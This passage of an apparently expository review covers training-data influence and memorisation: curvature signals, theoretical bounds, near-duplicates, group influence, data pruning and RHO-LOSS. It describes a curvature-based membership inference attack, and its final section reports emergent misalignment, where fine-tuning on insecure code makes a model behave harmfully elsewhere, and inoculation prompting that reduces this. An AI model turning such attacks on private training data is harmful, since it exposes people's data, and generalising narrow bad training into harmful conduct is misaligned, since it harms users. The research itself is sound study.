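| MNIST | 1% | 100.0% | 99.9% | – |
| MNIST | 10% | 99.9% | 99.5% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 97.4% | 94.5% | 97.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 92.9% | 90.0% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 90.9% | 94.8% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 84.3% | 91.0% | 91.9% |

A network can usually fit a random wrong label only by memorising it, so these results are good evidence that curvature detects memorisation. Curvature is less reliable on CIFAR-100, where each class has only 500 training images and many correctly labelled ones are also hard to predict.

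In networks trained without a weight penalty, 36 of the 60 highest-curvature images in CIFAR-100 and 45 of the top 100 in ImageNet belonged to pairs of duplicates with different labels, such as the same photograph labelled both "girl" and "baby". Garg and colleagues then added 250 duplicates of this kind to CIFAR-100. Of these, 121 were among the 200 images with the highest curvature, but none were in the top 200 when images were ranked by learning time.

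The formula for the Hessian explains why. If two identical images have different labels, the network can't become confident about both, so p(1 − p) stays high throughout training. A weight penalty makes the function less steep, which may be why fewer such pairs appeared near the top with one.

These pairs weren't among the examples with the highest memorisation scores. Garg and colleagues describe this as a failure of the scores, but a moderate score may be correct. Each of Feldman and Zhang's networks trained on a random 70% of the images. Suppose a network trained on only one copy gives both copies that copy's label, while a network trained on both or neither picks one of the two labels at random. Networks trained on the "girl" copy would then label it correctly 65% of the time, and networks trained without it would do so 15% of the time, so its memorisation score would be 0.5. Extreme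 curvature can therefore indicate a contradiction in the data without indicating extreme self-influence.

### A bound for classifiers

Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links*, looked for a theoretical reason why curvature should track memorisation. Their main theorem concerns a model trained without the example. If the loss always lies between 0 and L, then with high probability

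memorisation score ≤ (average trace of the Hessian at the example) / L + c.

The average is over the randomness of training. The proof compares the example with a nearby one:

1. Take the full model's loss on example i and the leave-one-out model's loss on another training example, j. Both models have trained on the example in question, so these losses should be similar. The proof bounds the difference using the models' average losses.
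2. Let j be a slightly displaced version of i. Expand the leave-one-out model's loss around i to relate its loss at i to its loss at j.
3. Average over displacements in all directions. The slope terms cancel, as they do for a point midway between two neighbours, and the curvature terms add up to the trace.
4. Combine the two comparisons to bound the difference between the two models' losses on i. Dividing by L turns this into a bound on the memorisation score.

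The theorem is useful only if the constant c is small. For n training examples, it is the sum of four terms:

- nβ/L, where β is the largest change in the average loss on new data when training omits one example.
- (4n − 1)γ/L, where γ bounds the gap between the average losses on training data and new data.
- 2(n − 1)Δ/L, where Δ bounds how much worse the model is than the best possible predictor.
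- ρ/(6L) times the average cubed length of the displacement, where ρ limits how fast the Hessian changes from one input to another.

The factor of n appears because the proof starts from averages over the whole dataset, and any single value in an average can vary n times as much as the average itself. The first three terms therefore grow with the dataset unless β, γ and Δ shrink at least as fast as 1/n.

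This is impossible for the second term because the proof sets γ to at least 2L/n, which makes the term at least 8 − 2/n. No memorisation score exceeds 1, so the inequality holds even when the curvature is zero and can't be used to distinguish a memorised example from any other.

A better proof might remove that minimum, but the difficulty would remain. To keep the second term below 1 for 50,000 examples, the gap between training and test loss must be less than L/200,000. If the loss counts errors, the average memorisation score equals this gap, by Feldman's identity. A gap that small would therefore mean almost no memorisation, whereas the accuracy gap on CIFAR-100 is about 24 percentage points.

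The need for a nearby example causes another problem. Ravikumar and colleagues note that we can always add a slightly displaced copy to the dataset. But a copy with the same label would make the original easy to predict and so lower the memorisation score we wanted to explain. They also suggest that two similar images from the same class may be close enough.

The experiments show a clearer relationship than the theorem guarantees. Ravikumar and colleagues averaged each image's curvature at the end of training across 1,000 of Feldman and Zhang's networks for CIFAR-100 and 100 for ImageNet. They sorted the images into 50 groups by memorisation score and plotted each group's average score against its highest curvature. The trend was roughly linear, but weaker for the lowest and highest scores, especially on ImageNet. Allowing the loss limit L to depend on the number of images in a group improved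 the fit.

This is evidence of a link between curvature and memorisation, but not a test of the theorem. An upper bound with a linear formula doesn't imply a linear relationship, because most examples could lie far below it. The highest curvature in a group also tends to increase with the number of images. The theorem uses the trace in models that haven't trained on the example, while the experiment measured the squared norm in networks, about 70% of which had trained on it.

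### Curvature and privacy

Two further theorems in the same paper concern differential privacy. At privacy level ε, adding or removing an example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. If a model is right about an example with probability q after training on it, it must therefore be right with probability at least q/e^ε without it. The difference gives

memorisation score ≤ 1 − e^(−ε).

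This bound contains no unknown constant. It is 0.10 for ε = 0.1 and 0.63 for ε = 1, but almost 1 for ε = 10, where it gives almost no protection. Ravikumar and colleagues trained 240 private networks on CIFAR-100 with ε between 1 and 50 and measured the scores of the dataset's 500 most memorised images. The scores rose with ε but stayed well below the bound. The other theorem limits average curvature in terms of ε, but its constant has the same problem as the one above.

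Ravikumar, Soufleri and Roy, in *Curvature Clues* (2024), used curvature to determine whether a model had trained on a given image. On average, curvature was higher for unseen images than for training images. This is consistent with the link between curvature and memorisation. Training on an image usually lowers its curvature because the model becomes more confident about it, but memorised images still tend to have higher curvature than other training images.

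This membership inference attack uses dozens of shadow models, but compares curvature instead of loss. It estimates the trace from the loss at slightly altered versions of the image, so it doesn't need access to the model's weights. Its AUROC was 77.5% on ImageNet, 93.5% on CIFAR-100 and 68.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 76.5%, 90.9% and 67.3% for the best earlier attacks in the comparison. Curvature therefore adds a little information beyond the loss.

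### A bound that includes the nearest neighbour

The theorem for classifiers doesn't include the distance to the example's neighbours, because it averages over displacements of a fixed size. Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) derived a bound that includes this distance in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images and generates new ones by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. Its loss on a training image is its average error when it reconstructs the image from noisy versions. The image's influence here is the change in this loss when the image is left out of training.

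Let d be the distance from the image to its nearest neighbour in the training set, and let κ be the average squared norm of the Hessian at the image in models trained without it. Then, with high probability,

influence ≤ C + sd + (3/2)κd² + (2/3)ρd³,

where C is a constant, s is small when training has converged, and ρ again limits how fast the Hessian changes.

The leave-one-out model has trained on the neighbour, so its loss there should be low and almost flat. The loss can become large at the missing image only if it curves upwards quickly along the way or the distance between the two is long. Halving the distance divides the curvature term by four, so an image with κ = 8 and d = 0.5 has the same term as one with κ = 2 and d = 1.

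This is the closest formal counterpart, for deep networks, to the rule that the error in estimating a point from its neighbours is proportional to the second derivative and the square of the spacing. That rule requires a neighbour on each side so that the slope cancels. Here one neighbour is enough, because training has made the slope at that neighbour small.

The flatness comes from the way inputs enter a network. Suppose the first layer multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W, and let b be the gradient of the loss with respect to Wx. The gradient for the weights is bxᵀ, and the gradient for the input is Wᵀb. If training has made the weight gradient small, then b is small, and so is the input gradient, unless x is very short or W is very large.

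Besides the limit on how fast the Hessian changes, the bound assumes that:

- the loss behaves like squared error;
- the input enters the network through a layer of weights, as in the calculation above;
- training reaches a low loss and a small gradient on every training example;
- the weights stay within a fixed limit;
- one constant C limits the difference between the full model's loss on any example and the leave-one-out model's loss on any other.

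For diffusion models, Sule and colleagues can show only that C is at most proportional to n, the number of images, which is again too large to be useful. The third assumption would give a much smaller C. If both models have a loss between 0 and some small number on every example they trained on, the two losses in the last assumption can't differ by more than that number. But a diffusion model's loss is computed partly on very noisy images, which contain too little information for accurate reconstruction even if the model has memorised the original.

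The proof also needs a correction where it replaces the Hessian's largest absolute eigenvalue with the Hessian's squared norm. This is valid if the norm is at least 1, but a Hessian whose only nonzero eigenvalue is 0.1 has a squared norm of only 0.01. Using the unsquared norm would fix the step, but κ would then be a different quantity.

### Copying in diffusion models

Sule and colleagues trained diffusion models on subsets of ImageNet and of CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, and generated 10,000 images at various points in training. They counted an image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. Copying fell sharply as the training set grew. When they trained a standard model on 128 ImageNet images, 99.8% of its outputs were copies after 150,000 steps. With 1,024 images the share peaked at 19.9%, and with 4,096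 they found only three copies, all at a single point in training.

Average curvature gave some warning of copying. The curvature of the training images rose with the share of copies, but it began rising before any copies appeared. On CelebA, the point where the curvature of validation images separated from that of training images was a better signal, and it coincided with an acceleration in copying. On ImageNet, the validation loss did not signal copying, because it kept falling even as the models copied more. Sule and colleagues suggest stopping training when the relative difference between the two curvatures peaks, but note that copying is already common by then.

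Curvature was much less informative about individual images. On ImageNet, the images that a model copied generally had higher average curvature than those it didn't. But once a model trained on CelebA was copying heavily, an image's curvature did not predict how many times it was copied. Sule and colleagues conclude that an image's curvature in the full model can't be used to predict this, which is why their bound uses a model trained without the image.

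They tested the bound by removing the ten most frequently copied images from the sets of 128 and 1,024 ImageNet images and retraining. For each removed image, they tracked the full model's loss minus the reduced model's loss, along with the reduced model's curvature. The loss difference fell sharply at first, levelled off, and fell again as copying became widespread. The curvature followed roughly the same pattern until the models had overfitted heavily. It then rose while the loss difference kept falling, which the researchers take as a sign that the link breaks down.

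The direction of these changes makes the result hard to interpret. A falling loss difference means that the full model's advantage over the reduced one is growing, and so is the images' influence. For most of training, then, curvature seems to have fallen while influence grew. An upper bound allows this, but we wouldn't expect it if curvature determined the amount of influence.

The experiment also doesn't test the most interesting part of the bound, the product of curvature and squared distance. A test would measure both quantities for many images and check whether their product predicts which images have the most influence. All ten images were among the most copied, and the researchers removed them together, so any that resembled each other lost those neighbours too. Some of the ImageNet measurements used the trace, although the bound uses the squared norm. Sule and colleagues call the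 bound "a plausibility argument".

### Sharpness of the learned distribution

Research on diffusion models also uses the Hessian of the logarithm of the model's learned probability density, which doesn't involve the training loss. This Hessian measures how quickly the density falls as we move away from a generated image. A memorised image sits on a narrow, isolated peak, where the Hessian has large negative eigenvalues.

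*Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Generative Models via Sharpness of Probability Landscapes* (Jeon, Kim and No, 2025) gives a way to estimate this sharpness with little computation. A diffusion model computes the score, the gradient of the log-density, at every step. For a normal distribution with variance σ², the average squared score is 1/σ², which is also the size of the second derivative of the log-density. A large score therefore indicates a narrow peak.

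Jeon and colleagues detected memorised prompts by measuring how much each prompt sharpened the density compared with no prompt. They tested the image generator Stable Diffusion with prompts known to reproduce training images and 500 ordinary prompts. Using four images per prompt and only the first of 50 denoising steps, the method separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.998 for version 1.4 and 0.991 for version 2.0. An earlier measure based on the score alone reached 0.992 and 0.980 at the same step.

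The best measure of sharpness depends on the stage of generation and the type of memorisation. *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability* (2026) argues that measures of overall size work well only when the log-density curves equally in all directions. This is roughly true while an image is still very noisy, but not near the end of generation. *Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* (2026) uses the Hessian's eigenvalues to estimate the number of directions in which an image can vary. On CIFAR-10, this number was lower for memorised images and separated them from others of similar visual complexity with an AUROC of 99.87%. The method in *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* (2026) can find the copied part of an image, but doesn't work well when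 a model has memorised a concept, such as a celebrity's appearance or an artist's style.

A sharp peak shows that the model can reproduce an image, but it doesn't show that any single training example is responsible. Jeon and colleagues made a model memorise a handwritten 9 by showing it the same image repeatedly. The peak at that image was sharp, but deleting one of the many copies would probably have left it almost unchanged, so each copy had very little influence.

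## Near-duplicates and groups: when single-example influence misleads

Examples that each have almost no influence can have a large influence together. If a dataset contains ten copies of an example, removing any one of them changes the model little because it still learns the example from the other nine, but removing all ten can change it a lot.

### Ten copies of one point

Suppose a model predicts wx, and training minimises the squared error plus a penalty of w². If the data consist of k copies of the point x = 1, y = 1, the total to minimise is

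k(1 − w)² + w²,

and the best weight is w = k/(k + 1). With ten copies, the model predicts 0.909 at x = 1. Removing one copy changes this by 0.009, and removing all ten changes it by 0.909.

| Copies in the data | Prediction at x = 1 | Effect of removing one copy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.009 |
| 9 | 0.900 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.033 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Each of the k copies has a leave-one-out error of 1/k and a leverage of 1/(k + 1), so its influence is their product, 1/(k(k + 1)). The k individual influences add up to 1/(k + 1), but the joint effect of the copies is k/(k + 1), k times as large.

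When we add copies instead of removing them, multiplying one copy's influence by the number of copies overestimates their combined effect. Adding the first copy to an empty dataset raises the prediction by 0.5. Ten times this is 5, but adding ten copies raises the prediction by only 0.909.

### Memorised text with low self-influence

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured how near-duplicates affect memorisation by fine-tuning GPT-Neo, a small language model with 1.3 billion weights, on questions and answers. The data contained 1,000 unique records and 100 others that each appeared as an original and four near-duplicates. Each near-duplicate had one random token of the answer replaced. The researchers trained 1,000 models, each on a random half of these 1,500 records, and estimated how much every record affected the loss on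 every record. This design is similar to Feldman and Zhang's.

| Average | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence (reduction in loss) | 1.410 | 0.495 |
| Similarity of the model's answer to the training answer (0 to 1) | 0.070 | 0.363 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

Near-duplicates cut self-influence by about two-thirds, yet the model's answers were five times as similar to the training text. The design explains the drop. When a model's half of the data omits a record, the chance that it also omits all four near-duplicates is only 1 in 16. About 94% of the models trained "without" the record had therefore seen a close copy. (Copies have to agree for this to happen, since duplicated images with conflicting labels make each other harder to predict.)

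Meeus and colleagues call these records "(near-)extractable", which seems slightly strong for an average similarity of 0.363. In one example, the model reproduced two sentences about the name "Chilean sea bass" word for word, but got the name's inventor and the decade wrong.

They also trained 1,000 image classifiers using 20,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. Among images with above-median self-influence, they looked for those with the smallest ratio of the largest influence to the second largest. In the most extreme case, an image had a self-influence of 0.6680, and a near-duplicate had an influence of 0.6681 on it. The next five cases also involved near-duplicates. This is good evidence that the ratio can find duplicates in real data, but six cases can't show how many it misses.

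Self-influence can stay high for duplicated images when networks train on random subsets, because some networks miss every copy. Suppose a network gets an image right only if it has trained on that image or a duplicate. In Feldman and Zhang's design, where each network trains on 70% of the data, the memorisation score would be 0.3 for an image with one duplicate and 0.09 for an image with two. If we instead removed one copy from the full dataset and retrained, both scores would be zero.

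Self-influence is therefore not a reliable measure of memorisation when a dataset contains near-duplicates. Extra copies of a text make a model more likely to reproduce it but lower its counterfactual memorisation. In *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) cite one study in which removing duplicates cut the amount of memorised text that models generated about tenfold, and another in which memorisation rose faster than the number of copies. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) reports that, on a dataset of chatbot conversations, duplicate counts had an AUROC of 0.96 for predicting which texts a model would memorise, compared with 0.79 for the loss.

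A low memorisation score for an example can mean that the model learned a general pattern or that it memorised another copy of the example. To tell which, we need to retrain without any of the copies. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) uses a definition that fits this approach, counting a text as part of the training data if the data contain any sequence within a set distance of it.

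### Adding up influences over a group

Influence functions estimate a group's effect by adding up the estimates for its members. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, using logistic regression on five datasets. For each dataset, they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. They made many of the groups from similar examples so that the estimates would be as inaccurate as possible. They then retrained the model without each group.

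The influence-function estimates ranked the groups well, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but usually underestimated the effect of removing them. An influence function treats the weight-space curvature as fixed, but removing a group also removes its contribution to the curvature, so the weights move further than predicted.

For m identical copies, Koh and colleagues derive a correction that divides the summed estimate by

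1 − m × leverage of one copy.

This correction is exact for squared error. In the ten-copy example, the influence function estimates a total effect of 0.083. Each copy has a leverage of 1/11, so the divisor for the group is 1 − 10/11 = 1/11, and the corrected effect is 0.909. The divisor depends on how much other data supports the same prediction, so it can differ greatly between groups. Koh and colleagues constructed cases where these differences made the ranking unreliable, but did not explain why the ranking worked so well on real data.

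Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, partly explain why summed influence estimates can be too small yet still rank groups correctly. If most examples have similar leverage, their estimates are all too small by a similar factor, which preserves the ranking. Rubinstein and Hopkins propose dividing each example's estimate by 1 minus its leverage before adding. On five image, text and audio tasks, this was much more accurate than the usual sum when they removed between 0.1% and 5% of the data. In one task, classifying cats and dogs, the usual sum also ranked the groups wrongly.

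Their guarantee assumes that different examples overlap little, an assumption that near-duplicates violate. In the ten-copy example, rescaling gives the right answer for one copy, 0.0091, but underestimates the total for all ten as 0.091.

A Newton step is more accurate because it recalculates the curvature after removing the group. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025) quantifies the improvement for logistic regression on Gaussian data. If we remove k random examples and the model has d features, with d much larger than k, the influence function's error is roughly √(d/k) times the Newton step's. For 4 examples and 400 features, that is a factor of ten. However, each group needs its own Newton step calculation.

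Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, instead add a term for each pair of examples. They show that, for classifiers, two similar examples are redundant if their labels agree and complementary if their labels differ. This fits the earlier finding that pairs from opposite classes determine a decision boundary. Their estimates ranked groups substantially better than the usual sum in six combinations of datasets and models, including small neural networks.

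This method still adds up the weight changes as if the curvature were fixed. Removing all ten copies in the example raises the squared error at x = 1 by 0.99. The usual sum predicts a rise of 0.015, and adding the pairwise term increases the prediction to only 0.022. A method can therefore rank groups well and still greatly underestimate the effect of removing duplicates.

### One outlier can hide another

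Masking occurs when one outlier makes another look unimportant. For example, we can fit a line through the origin to ten ordinary points, five at (1, −1) and five at (−1, 1), and two outliers at (10, 10). The ordinary points lie on a line of slope −1.

| Points removed | Slope | Change in slope |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.905 | – |
| One outlier | 0.818 | 0.087 |
| Both outliers | −1.000 | 1.905 |

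If one outlier is removed, the model predicts 8.2 at x = 10, so that outlier's leave-one-out error is only 1.8. If both are removed, it predicts −10 and the error rises to 20.

Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, give an exact formula for the change in slope when we remove a set of points:

(sum of x × training error over the removed points) / (sum of x² over the remaining points).

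Each outlier has a training error of 0.952. Removing one gives 9.52/110, and removing both gives 19.05/10. The numerator only doubles, but the denominator shrinks by a factor of 11 because the outliers provided almost all of the variation in x.

*Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) proves that as two such outliers move further away together, the sum of their individual effects approaches zero, while their joint effect generally doesn't. If we move both outliers to (100, 100), removing one changes the slope by 0.001 and removing both changes it by 2.0.

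A few data points can determine a study's conclusion. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work on a microcredit trial in which dropping 15 of more than 16,500 households reversed the sign of the result and made it statistically significant.

Researchers tested several methods for finding sets of points whose removal reverses the sign of a fitted slope. In one test, 1,000 simulated points followed a downward slope, but 10 distant points made the fitted slope positive. Methods that rank points by individual influence selected both ordinary and distant points, and removing these didn't reverse the sign. A greedy method, which repeatedly removes the most influential point and refits the line, found exactly the 10 distant points. It was the only method that passed all their tests.

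The greedy method can still fail. Konrad and Kuschnig give an example with five points in which the most influential set of three doesn't include the most influential single point. The greedy method removes that point first and can't put it back. Checking every possible set is rarely practical: for sets of 10 out of 100 points, it would take about 200 days at a microsecond per set. For the slope of a single variable, they give a much faster method that always finds the best set of k points:

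1. Start with a guess η for the largest possible change in slope.
2. Give each point a score of x × training error + ηx².
3. Select the k points with the highest scores and calculate the change from removing them.
4. Use this change as the new η, and repeat until the selected set stays the same.

Removing a point with a large x² makes the slope more sensitive to the other removals, and the second part of the score accounts for this interaction.

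A group's effect can also be smaller than its members' effects suggest. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) calls this cancellation, and calls the opposite case amplification. For instance, two outliers that pull a fitted line in opposite directions can each have a large influence but little joint effect.

### Predictable from which data?

Removing a set of examples changes little if a model trained on the remaining data already predicts every example in the set. This extends the earlier premise that an example adds little if it can be predicted from the rest of the data, but for groups "the rest" must exclude the whole set. The earlier proof for a single example also works for a set.

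Testing each example against a dataset that still contains the others doesn't establish this. In the ten-copy example, the same point has a leave-one-out error of 0.1 when nine other copies remain, 0.5 when one remains, and 1 when none do. Whether an example is predictable therefore depends on which other examples remain, and can change after every removal.

The error from function curvature also depends on which data remain. For points spaced 0.1 apart on the curve x², removing a point together with its two neighbours, rather than alone, raises the error at that point from 0.01 to 0.04, because the nearest remaining points are twice as far away.

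### Duplicates that aren't exact

Removing every copy of a text is difficult if the copies differ slightly. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured the effect of such copies by adding artificial 100-token passages, along with altered versions of them, to the training data of four language models. They then tested how well membership inference attacks could detect the original passages, and calculated how many exact copies would have had the same effect as the altered ones.

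A copy with 10 tokens replaced was worth 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy, depending on the model, and one with half its tokens replaced was still worth 0.13 to 0.19. Shared wording mattered more than shared meaning. In GPT-Neo, paraphrases were worth 0.13 to 0.34, while copies with 15 tokens replaced at random were worth 0.43.

Inexact copies are also common in real data. Shilov and colleagues examined SlimPajama, a dataset of 627 billion tokens whose creators had already removed near-identical documents. They chose 100 sequences that each appeared verbatim about 1,000 times and searched 5% of the dataset for altered versions. They estimated that each sequence had about 4,000 further copies that differed by at most 14 edits, and more than 20,000 that differed by at most 50.

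If each of the closer copies is worth at least 0.6 of an exact one, as in the experiments, deleting all 1,000 exact copies would leave the equivalent of at least 2,400 exact copies. The researchers deliberately chose highly repeated sequences, so these are not typical. Some come from templates, such as Wikipedia articles about French communes that change only the name and a few facts.

Small differences between copies of a text can also defeat protections against memorisation. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open language model trained with a loss that skips some tokens in each passage. A fixed rule skips the same tokens whenever the passage appears, so the model shouldn't learn the whole text. But a one-token shift between the Project Gutenberg version of a book and a version elsewhere on the web changed which tokens the loss skipped. The model could then memorise the entire passage, because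 the loss on one version included tokens it had skipped in the other.

What counts as a duplicate may also depend on the model. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) compared the loss gradients for 1,000 documents with those for altered or translated versions. In weaker models, the gradients for a document and its translation were often no more similar than those for two unrelated documents. In more capable models, they were clearly more similar, so the two versions pushed the weights in similar directions.

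They describe the resulting redundancy with a simple model. If n documents express K different meanings equally often, and ρ is the average gradient similarity between documents with the same meaning, the effective number of documents is about

n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K).

For 10,000 documents with 1,000 meanings, this is about 5,000 if ρ is 0.1 and 1,700 if ρ is 0.5. The same dataset contains less independent information for a model that recognises more of the shared meanings. The evidence for how this affects training is less direct, because the training experiments repeated exact documents instead of using translations.

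The two studies measured different effects, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with Shilov and colleagues' finding that wording matters more than meaning. A translation can push a model's weights in the same direction as the original without making the model more likely to reproduce the original's exact words. Shilov and colleagues also used fairly small models, and note that the balance might differ in larger models trained from scratch.

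## Choosing, pruning and correcting training data

If an example adds little when the rest of the data predict it, we should be able to drop many such examples without much harm to the model. This works best when data are plentiful and labels are accurate. When data are scarce, or labels near the decision boundary are unreliable, keeping the predictable examples is usually better.

### Keeping the hard examples or the easy ones

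Pruning methods score examples by difficulty, for instance by their distance from a decision boundary, and use the scores to choose which examples to train on. In *Beyond Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues used such scores to reach higher accuracy with fewer examples. It helped to keep the hard examples when data were plentiful and the easy ones when data were scarce.

In *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025) derive a similar reversal for a linear classifier on normally distributed inputs. A generator labels the training data using a boundary that may be slightly wrong. A pruner then keeps either the examples closest to its own boundary (the hard ones) or those farthest from it (the easy ones). With abundant data and an accurate pruner, keeping the hard examples gives the lowest test error if the generator is accurate, while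 keeping the easy ones is best if the generator is inaccurate.

This happens because wrong labels are concentrated near the boundary. Suppose the generator's boundary is tilted so that it mislabels 14% of all examples. It mislabels 42% of the examples that are 0.1 standard deviations from the true boundary, but only 2% of those at 1 standard deviation. A pruner that keeps the hard examples therefore keeps the least reliable labels. Noise and curvature both make an example hard to predict from its neighbours, so difficulty alone doesn't show which one is the cause.

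These comparisons are between subsets of the same size. In simulations, a subset of hard examples beat the full dataset only when data were abundant and the generator was accurate. With little data, an inaccurate generator, or both, training on the full dataset gave the lowest error. Dropping predictable examples may reduce accuracy only slightly, but the usual benefit is to save computation rather than to improve accuracy.

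Dohmatob and colleagues also tested pruning on ImageNet photographs that a model had labelled. The easy subset was better when the labelling model had trained on 160,000 images, but the hard subset was better when that model had trained on 1.2 million, and came close to the accuracy from true labels. The larger training set also improved the labels, so this test can't separate the effect of more data from that of better labels.

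The evidence from language models is less direct. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, a model with 32 billion weights scored 16.5% before fine-tuning. It scored 53.3% after training on 59,000 problems and 56.7% after training on 1,000 chosen from them. But on the hardest AIME questions, accuracy was 28.4% with 1,000 examples and 64.9% with a million. Dohmatob and colleagues suggest the original model was already a good generator for most problems but a poor one for the hardest. The results match the theory only loosely, because the figures come from separate studies with different data and a larger model wrote the solutions in the curated sets.

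A model can also be too weak to learn from hard examples. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model with 1.5 billion weights on mathematics problems of five difficulty levels. The model scored 29.0% on level 4 after training on only levels 1 to 3, compared with 12.5% after training on all five. The easy levels also gave better results than a random subset of the same size. The training method compares several attempts at each problem, so if every attempt fails, the model gets no information about which was better.

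Pruning also removes many examples at once, and examples that each look redundant can matter a great deal together, as with the ten identical points. A safe method therefore has to check that a model trained on the remaining examples still predicts the removed ones.

### Why low-curvature images make good small datasets

Memorised images tend to have high input-loss curvature, and removing them from ImageNet lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. For small datasets, however, Garg and Roy (2023) found in *Samples with Low Loss Curvature Improve Data Efficiency* that low-curvature images work better. They trained networks on the lowest-curvature images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using between 1 and 100 images per class. At small sizes, their method outperformed other ways of choosing a subset by up to 9%.

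The selected images were clear, centred and typical of their class. High-curvature images included a truck seen from behind and a deer in a fiery landscape. More than 2,000 images had low curvature in all six network architectures tested. Subsets chosen with any of these architectures beat random subsets by 5.3% on average. The method also penalises high curvature around the selected images during training, so the choice of images may not explain the whole improvement.

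A simple example shows how both results can hold. Suppose 90% of horse photographs show the animal from the side, and ten unusual views make up 1% each. A model recognises a view once it has trained on one example of it. If we can keep only one photograph, a side view lets the model recognise 90% of horses, and an unusual view only 1%. After that, another side view adds nothing, while each new unusual view adds one percentage point. In a large dataset, removing one of thousands of side views has no effect because the model still trains on the others, but removing the only example of an unusual view lowers the share of horses it recognises by one percentage point.

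Influence measures the size of a change, not whether it improves the model. A mislabelled example can have a large influence and make the model worse. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, removing certain handwritten digits mainly changed how much predictions varied between training runs.

### Already learnt, not learnable or worth learning

During training, a high loss can mean that an example contains something new or that its label is wrong. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, separate these cases with a method called RHO-LOSS. It first trains a second model on held-out data, meaning data that the main model doesn't train on. Each training example then gets the score

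loss of the main model so far − loss of the held-out model.

At each step, the method draws a large batch of candidates and trains on those with the highest scores. These invented values show how the score works:

| Training image | Loss of the main model | Loss of the held-out model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary shirt, already learnt | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| A shirt labelled "shoe", not learnable | 4.0 | 4.1 | −0.1 |
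| A style of coat not yet learnt, worth learning | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 |

The mislabelled shirt has the highest loss, so a method that chose examples by loss alone would train on it first. Subtracting the held-out loss removes the part of an example's loss that remains after training on other data. The coat keeps a high score because the held-out model has learned its style from other photographs, which shows that the pattern is real and the main model can still learn it.

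On Clothing-1M, a large collection of images from the web, RHO-LOSS needed 18 times fewer training steps than training in random order and reached 2% higher final accuracy. But each step takes more computation because the method calculates losses for candidate examples that it then discards.

RHO-LOSS can't distinguish a rare but correct example from a mislabelled one if nothing similar appears in the held-out data. Both models have a high loss in either case, so the score is close to zero. Feldman's long-tail argument suggests that some of these rare examples are worth memorising, so RHO-LOSS may miss useful examples whose patterns don't appear in the held-out data.

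### Newer scores for individual examples

*Laplace Sample Information* (Kaiser, Schwethelm and colleagues, 2025) scores an example by retraining the model without it and measuring how much the distribution over weights changes. It approximates the distributions with and without the example by normal distributions, each centred on the trained weights with the inverse Hessian of the total loss as its covariance. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. In linear regression, the part of the score that depends on the label is closely related to Cook's distance. The rest depends only on leverage, so even a perfectly predicted outlier gets a positive score. In the earlier five-point example, if all the points lie on the line, the one at x = 10 scores 0.91 and the one at x = 3 scores 0.01. To save computation, Kaiser and colleagues retrain only a small classifier on features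 from a frozen network. Most examples get low scores and a few get high ones. Two of their datasets are subsets of ImageNet, which the frozen network had already been trained on, so some unusual images may look more predictable than they are.

*Importance Sampling for Nonlinear Models* (Rajmohan and Roosta, 2025) extends leverage to nonlinear models. It describes each example by the average gradient of its error along a straight line from zero weights to the current weights, together with its error at zero weights, then calculates leverage from these descriptions as if the model were linear. For linear regression, this gives the ordinary leverage plus the example's share of the total squared training error, up to a constant factor. Sampling examples by this score provably keeps the total loss at given weights close to its value on the full dataset. The theory assumes at least as many examples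 as weights, which excludes many large networks.

### Making an unwanted trait expected

In fine-tuning, we can also reduce an example's influence without removing it, by changing its prompt so that the model already gives the response a high probability. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inoculation Prompting* with mathematics answers that were both in Spanish and in capital letters. They added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts and left it out during testing. The model then almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals. In another dataset, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model used Spanish about 60% of the time, but when they added the instruction to the prompts for the Spanish half, it reliably used French.

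The method also reduces emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave harmfully in unrelated situations. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced this effect for three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. An instruction of similar form that didn't mention the trait had no such effect. They also taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The instruction "You are Bob" then worked about as well as asking for Spanish directly, although a similar test with capital letters gave a weaker effect.

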